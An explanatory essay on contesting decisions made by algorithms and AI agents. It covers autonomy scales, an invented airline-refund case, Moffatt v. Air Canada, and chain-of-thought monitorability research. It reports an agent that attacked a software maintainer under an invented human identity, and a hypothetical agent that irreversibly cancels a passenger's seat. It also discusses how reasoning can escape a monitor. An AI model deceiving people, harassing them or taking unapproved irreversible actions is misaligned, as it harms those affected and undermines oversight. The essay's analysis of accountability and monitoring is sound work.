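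Having something at stake doesn't guarantee that people will read what they receive. In other interviews for her thesis, Yurrita Semperena gave people an information sheet about the Amsterdam software. A few said they looked at it only because the interview required it, and some found grounds for objecting only after reading it. All the interviewees had university degrees, so many welfare claimants would probably find the sheet harder to understand.

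Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that people wanted help understanding and contesting decisions. The trained helpers that Idaho's Medicaid programme now pays for might therefore help its participants more than a shorter formula would.

A right of appeal may also reassure volunteers more easily than it reassures the people a system affects, as the surveys of benefit recipients suggest.

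None of these experiments measured real appeals. The figures on Medicare Advantage refusals and Idaho's care budgets cover real appeals, but neither set compares a simple system with a complex one, so they don't show how many more errors people would correct if they could follow the calculation.

A large insurer or lender that uses a scorecard could test whether people appeal more often when they can see it. It could randomly send half of the people it refuses the usual letter, and the other half their full record and the scorecard. If doing so raised the appeal rate from 11.5%, the rate in Medicare Advantage, to 15%, a test with about 1,500 refusals in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Medicare Advantage plans together issue that total of 3,000 refusals in less than seven hours.

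To establish whether the scorecard helped, independent reviewers would have to recheck a random sample of cases from both groups, including people who never appealed, and count the remaining errors. More appeals would not be enough proof, because some might overturn correct decisions.

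## Designing AI agents whose actions can be challenged

A borrower who can see her bank's scorecard has one calculation to check. An AI agent may take dozens of steps to reach a decision and then act on it. An airline's refund agent might look up a booking, search the company's policies, write to the customer, and refund her or cancel her ticket. If the customer thinks the outcome is wrong, she has to find out which step caused it.

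Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to settle a claim and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. About 18% of claims then contain at least one mistake. Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so fewer than 18% should end with the wrong answer. But if an agent misreads a date at step three, the 17 steps after it can look reasonable and still lead to the wrong one.

The information an agent works from may also change after it decides. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user sets an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and can change them as new information arrives. It can bring in other agents that the deployer didn't pick. Its behaviour may drift as it deals with more people, and locking the model doesn't prevent this if the agent keeps notes from earlier cases.

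Two runs of an agent on identical information may end differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If an agent refuses the same claim in three runs out of ten, either the three refusals or the seven approvals are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between equally good models as evidence against a decision, and disagreement between runs of a single system is similar. A customer can't discover this inconsistency, because only the deployer can run her case again.

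The deployer may not know what went wrong either. Reed and colleagues describe how the company that trained the model knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it, and the companies that adapt and deploy it may never hear about those weaknesses, often because of commercial confidentiality.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some conditions make it impossible to hold anyone to account. They identified 20 such conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. It is much easier to hold someone to account when an airline or a benefits office runs the agent, because the customer at least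 knows whom to complain to.

### Five levels of autonomy

A deployer can avoid some of these problems by giving an agent less freedom. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | The user's role | In a benefits office |
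|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and asks for help | A caseworker decides claims and has the agent summarise documents |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work and can take over | The caseworker checks income while the agent checks addresses |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice while the agent leads | The agent works through a claim and asks how to treat unusual income |
| 4 | Approver: helps only when the agent is stuck or needs consent | The agent decides, but asks before it stops a payment |
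| 5 | Observer: can watch the agent or switch it off | The agent decides and stops payments by itself |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. A very capable agent may have to ask before every action, while a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. Autonomy also differs from the range of things an agent can do. An agent that can only use a calculator, but does so all day without supervision, has high autonomy even though it can do very little.

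*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues that ties autonomy more closely to capability. They suggest that higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI grows more capable. The two scales' labels are easy to confuse because "consultant" refers to the AI on the earlier scale and the human on the newer one. Companies can use the newer scale to decide how closely to supervise an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts it and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

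The level is only part of what matters to someone challenging a decision. The scale describes the user, meaning whoever asked the agent to do something. In a benefits office, that is the caseworker, not the claimant. A claimant could find it harder to challenge a level 1 decision by a caseworker who kept no notes than a level 5 decision with a complete log. She also needs someone with the power to reverse the decision, which the scale doesn't cover.

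Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The body would test the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add more and more human involvement until it passed. A new tool or setting would require a new certificate. If the office's agent has a level 4 certificate and nobody approved the decision to stop a claimant's payments, she could use the certificate to show that something went wrong, without understanding the model.

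### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's text. In a "router", the model chooses between paths that people have written. In more autonomous systems, it chooses which functions to run and with what inputs, and at the next level, when to continue or stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

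Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and products and found many foreseeable harms from fully autonomous agents and no clear benefit. They conclude that risks to people grow as people give up control. One mistake leads to others over a series of steps, and language models can treat similar cases differently. Developers can block dangerous actions, such as sending data to outsiders, as long as they control the code an agent can use, but they can't foresee everything an agent might do with code it writes itself.

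In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong argument for a human check before an irreversible step, but it gives less reason to stop an agent from sorting photographs by itself, since anyone can undo a bad result.

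In decisions about people, an agent that writes new code for each claim may apply a different rule to each claimant, and no authority could publish those rules in advance. French senators raised the same objection to algorithms that revise their own rules.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could make up for human error and irrationality, and that very advanced AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control of even the most advanced AI. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow two exceptions: when the information is so complex that people may make the result worse, and when the agent runs in a sealed test environment and can't affect anyone outside it. Narrow scope is another defence, as with the eye test that works alone but looks for only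 one disease.

The objection also depends on what counts as full autonomy. In their text, Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their list of autonomy levels doesn't mention constraints. A programming agent confined to a sealed environment would therefore be at the top of the list without meeting the definition. The definition is more sensible than the list, because the harm comes from what the code can access.

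### One refund, two designs

In an invented example, Lena's flight is due to leave at 9:00. She gives up waiting and goes home, and the plane leaves at 12:20, 200 minutes late. The airline refunds passengers if it cancels their flight, or if the flight leaves at least 180 minutes late and they did not board. The airline's flight record first shows an estimated departure of 11:40, a delay of 160 minutes, and someone corrects it that evening.

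Under the first design, an agent handles the whole claim with whatever tools it needs. It reads Lena's email in the afternoon, finds the 11:40 estimate, searches the policies and refuses the refund. Because she did not board, it also cancels her flight home, and another passenger buys the seat.

If the airline keeps only the emails, Lena has only a refusal to challenge. She could ask the agent why it refused, but Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will give a plausible explanation that may be unrelated to the truth. An employee who reruns the claim the next day gets an approval because the flight record has changed, but he can't tell whether the first answer came from the old estimate, an outdated policy page or chance.

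The airline could instead save every instruction and tool result, the policy text and the model version. Such records are relevant under the draft American evidence rule. The employee could then find the 11:40 estimate, change it to 12:20 and replay the claim ten times. If the agent refuses every time with the old figure but approves nine times with the new one, the estimate probably caused the refusal.

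The second design is a fixed workflow, in which people set the steps in advance and use a model only inside some of them. The model reads Lena's email and the airline's records, and extracts three facts: whether the airline cancelled the flight (*c*), how many minutes late it left (*d*), and whether she boarded (*b*). Ordinary code then applies a written rule:

refund if *c* = yes, or if *d* ≥ 180 and *b* = no

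A person must approve any step that the airline can't undo, such as giving up Lena's seat home. The refusal letter includes the rule, the three facts and the source of each.

| | Agent with free use of tools | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Record | A long log, if the airline keeps one | Three facts with their sources, the rule, and the name of anyone who approved a step |
| What the airline can rerun | The whole claim with saved inputs, though the answer may vary | The rule, with the same answer every time |
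| What Lena can correct | Whatever she can find out about | The 160-minute figure |
| Who can reverse the refusal | An employee, if the airline gives one the power | An employee who enters the right figure |
| Her seat home | Gone before anyone looks | Safe unless a person approves the cancellation |

The fixed workflow makes the same mistake as the agent because it reads the same flight record. But Lena can see the 160 minutes in her letter and reply with a photograph of the departures board. The airline can also search its records for everyone else it refused because of that figure, and pay all of them after one complaint.

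The fixed workflow also has disadvantages. Its rule doesn't cover a passenger who missed her flight because she was in hospital, while a free agent might find a policy on medical emergencies and apply it. The airline could send unusual claims to an employee, but the model or the passenger would have to identify them first. Suppose the free agent gets 30 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and challenges correct 20% of the errors, leaving 24. If the workflow gets 50 wrong, challenges must correct more than 52% of them to leave fewer errors than the free agent does.

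Human approval can also become a formality. An employee who has to approve 300 cancellations in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4. Asking for approval only when a step is irreversible helps, because the employee gets fewer requests and can give each one more attention.

### Air Canada's chatbot

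A deployer might try to blame the AI for a mistake. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that contradicted this.

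Moffatt bought two tickets at the full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the application. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of the site against another.

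Records also affected the outcome of the case. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and might have lost without it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted the figure of $380 per flight that Moffatt said an employee had given by phone. Air Canada might have defended itself better with a fuller record.

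The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Because the tribunal showed its arithmetic, anyone can see that the damages are $20 too low. The two tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38. Moffatt had correctly added these up to $1,640.36, but the tribunal mistakenly corrected the total to $1,630.36. It also overstated the reduced fare for the first flight by $10.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step, since earlier law already dealt with people's liability for their pre-programmed tools. In an email to fellow lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) cautioned that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Higher courts may want a fuller one. Reed and colleagues note that people aren't legally responsible for every failure of an agent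 or machine. Their liability depends on what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took, and the actions of an agent that chooses its own methods are harder to foresee than a chatbot's misstatement of a policy.

Moffatt won because the chatbot gave misleading advice, which Lena's airline never did. She would have to prove that she met the conditions of the refund policy, so the three facts in her letter would help her more than the Moffatt ruling.

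Deployers can't count on their suppliers to take the blame. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, part of the terms for customers who build applications with its AI services, makes those customers responsible for strong technical controls on what their applications decide and do.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

Some jobs vary too much for a fixed workflow, and a deployer that uses an agent for them may want to monitor its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another model can check this text for signs of problems. Monitorability is how well such an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from the information available to it.

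OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a deployer can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model and having it reason at length. Such a model can be about as capable as a large one that reasons briefly. Its reasoning is probably easier to monitor because a large model does more calculation for each word it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text.

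To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. It then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and programming problems. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models that did equally well on standard tests in those subjects.

It measured monitorability with 13 kinds of evaluation. In one kind, researchers add a hint to a problem and check whether a monitor can tell from the written reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In another, a problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. The score on the published graph is, on the usual definition,

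share of cases with the property that the monitor catches × share of cases without it that the monitor clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the answers that relied on a hint and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none.

The smaller model's advantage costs money. Suppose a large model costs 10 cents per 1,000 words and answers a question in 1,000 words, while a small one costs 1 cent per 1,000 words but needs 20,000 words to do equally well. The answer then costs 20 cents from the small model and 10 cents from the large one. OpenAI calls this extra computing cost a "monitorability tax".

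It also uses the term for a loss of capability. With 20 cents to spend, the deployer could have let the large model write 2,000 words and got slightly better answers. Choosing the small model means giving up that improvement for reasoning that is much easier to monitor. The small model may also take longer to answer, which OpenAI left out of the comparison. A customer can probably wait a minute for a refund decision, but that is too long for a caller on the phone.

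OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, perhaps by chance. The capability tests covered only mathematics, science and programming, so the trade-off might differ for refunds or benefit claims. The result also doesn't mean that every small model is easy to monitor, since a weak model may be worse at using written reasoning. A deployer would have to repeat the comparison on its own cases.

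### Reasons for a monitor and reasons for Lena

A monitor may be able to read an agent's reasoning without that reasoning giving a customer grounds for a challenge. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides monitorability into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both.

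Lena's agent could do well on both and still be wrong. It might write that the flight left 160 minutes late, that the policy requires 180, and that it should therefore refuse. A monitor looking for deception or bias would find nothing wrong, because the reasoning is clear, complete and honest. Only someone who knows that the plane left at 12:20 can see the mistake, and Lena doesn't normally see the agent's reasoning. Some suppliers don't release their models' full reasoning.

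A customer might learn less by asking the agent directly, because she usually sees only its reply. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, monitors learned more if they could read both the models' replies and the reasoning they produced while answering.

Abiri argues that a reason inside a system isn't enough if the people affected can't understand it. An airline could use the monitored text to find errors and still send Lena the short letter from the fixed workflow. If the airline uses a free agent, an employee could check the agent's stated facts against the records and put them in a letter. That letter would tell Lena what the airline believes about her case, but it wouldn't prove that those facts determined the answer.

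### What companies have chosen

Some companies already limit how much their agents decide. In December 2024, Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when needed. It recommended fixed workflows for well-defined tasks because they are more predictable. In October 2025, Salesforce, which sells customer service agents, introduced Agent Script, a language that lets companies specify the steps an agent must always take and leave the rest to a model.

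The Information reported in December 2025 that Vivint, a home security company, had instructed its Salesforce agent to send a satisfaction survey after every contact with a customer, but sometimes the agent didn't. Vivint and Salesforce solved the problem with a fixed trigger that sends the survey automatically.

These companies chose fixed steps for reliability, much as Allegheny County chose a weighted sum because it was easy to deploy. A fixed step benefits a customer if it works more often, but it helps her challenge a decision only if the company tells her what the step is.

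Microsoft has proposed limits on the models themselves. In September 2026 it began a public consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide the development of the company's models from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

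Under the draft, a refund agent that couldn't finish a claim within the rules would have to stop, and a person could take over. This deliberately gives up some capability, since some customers would wait longer for an answer. But the person in control would be the airline's employee, not Lena. Shutting the agent down wouldn't restore a seat it had already cancelled. An agent can also follow every rule and still rely on a wrong departure time. Lena would still need a record and a person willing to correct it.

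### Letting a capable model write the rule

A deployer that wants a simple decision rule can still use a very capable model to write the rule or the code, and then have people or software check the result before anyone uses it. The airline's model could read the refund policies and 10,000 past claims, then propose a few lines like the rule that decided Lena's case. Employees and lawyers can read those lines, and the model takes no part in applying them.

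With a rule this short, a computer can check every possible case. If delays run from 0 to 1,440 minutes and the other two facts are each yes or no, there are 5,764 combinations. The airline could confirm that a longer delay never turns a refund into a refusal. A similar check would have caught the German credit model that refused someone a loan but would have approved a larger one for the same person.

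Larger programs have too many possible inputs to try one by one, but a mathematical proof can cover them all. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust or understand the model that wrote it. Writing such proofs by hand can take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

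Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One set of proofs, for a library for RISC-V computer chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proofs don't cover larger inputs or multi-threaded programs.

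The airline may lose some accuracy by using the rule in place of the model that wrote it. It can measure the loss by running both on past claims it knows the correct answers to. It can also keep the model as a second opinion. If the rule and the model disagree on 60 out of 1,000 claims, an employee could review those 60, which would probably include the claim from the passenger in hospital.

The airline can't use a proof to check whether a flight really left at 11:40, and a proof covers only the property that somebody chose to prove. Officials could have proved that Robodebt's software divided every income by 26 correctly, and the debts would still have been false. If they had tried to prove that nobody who reported their earnings correctly would get a debt, the proof would have failed, because a woman who worked for only half the year could report her earnings correctly and still get one.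 A rule's designers may choose a property that the rule is bound to satisfy, so the people affected by the rule need to be able to read and dispute both the property and the rule.
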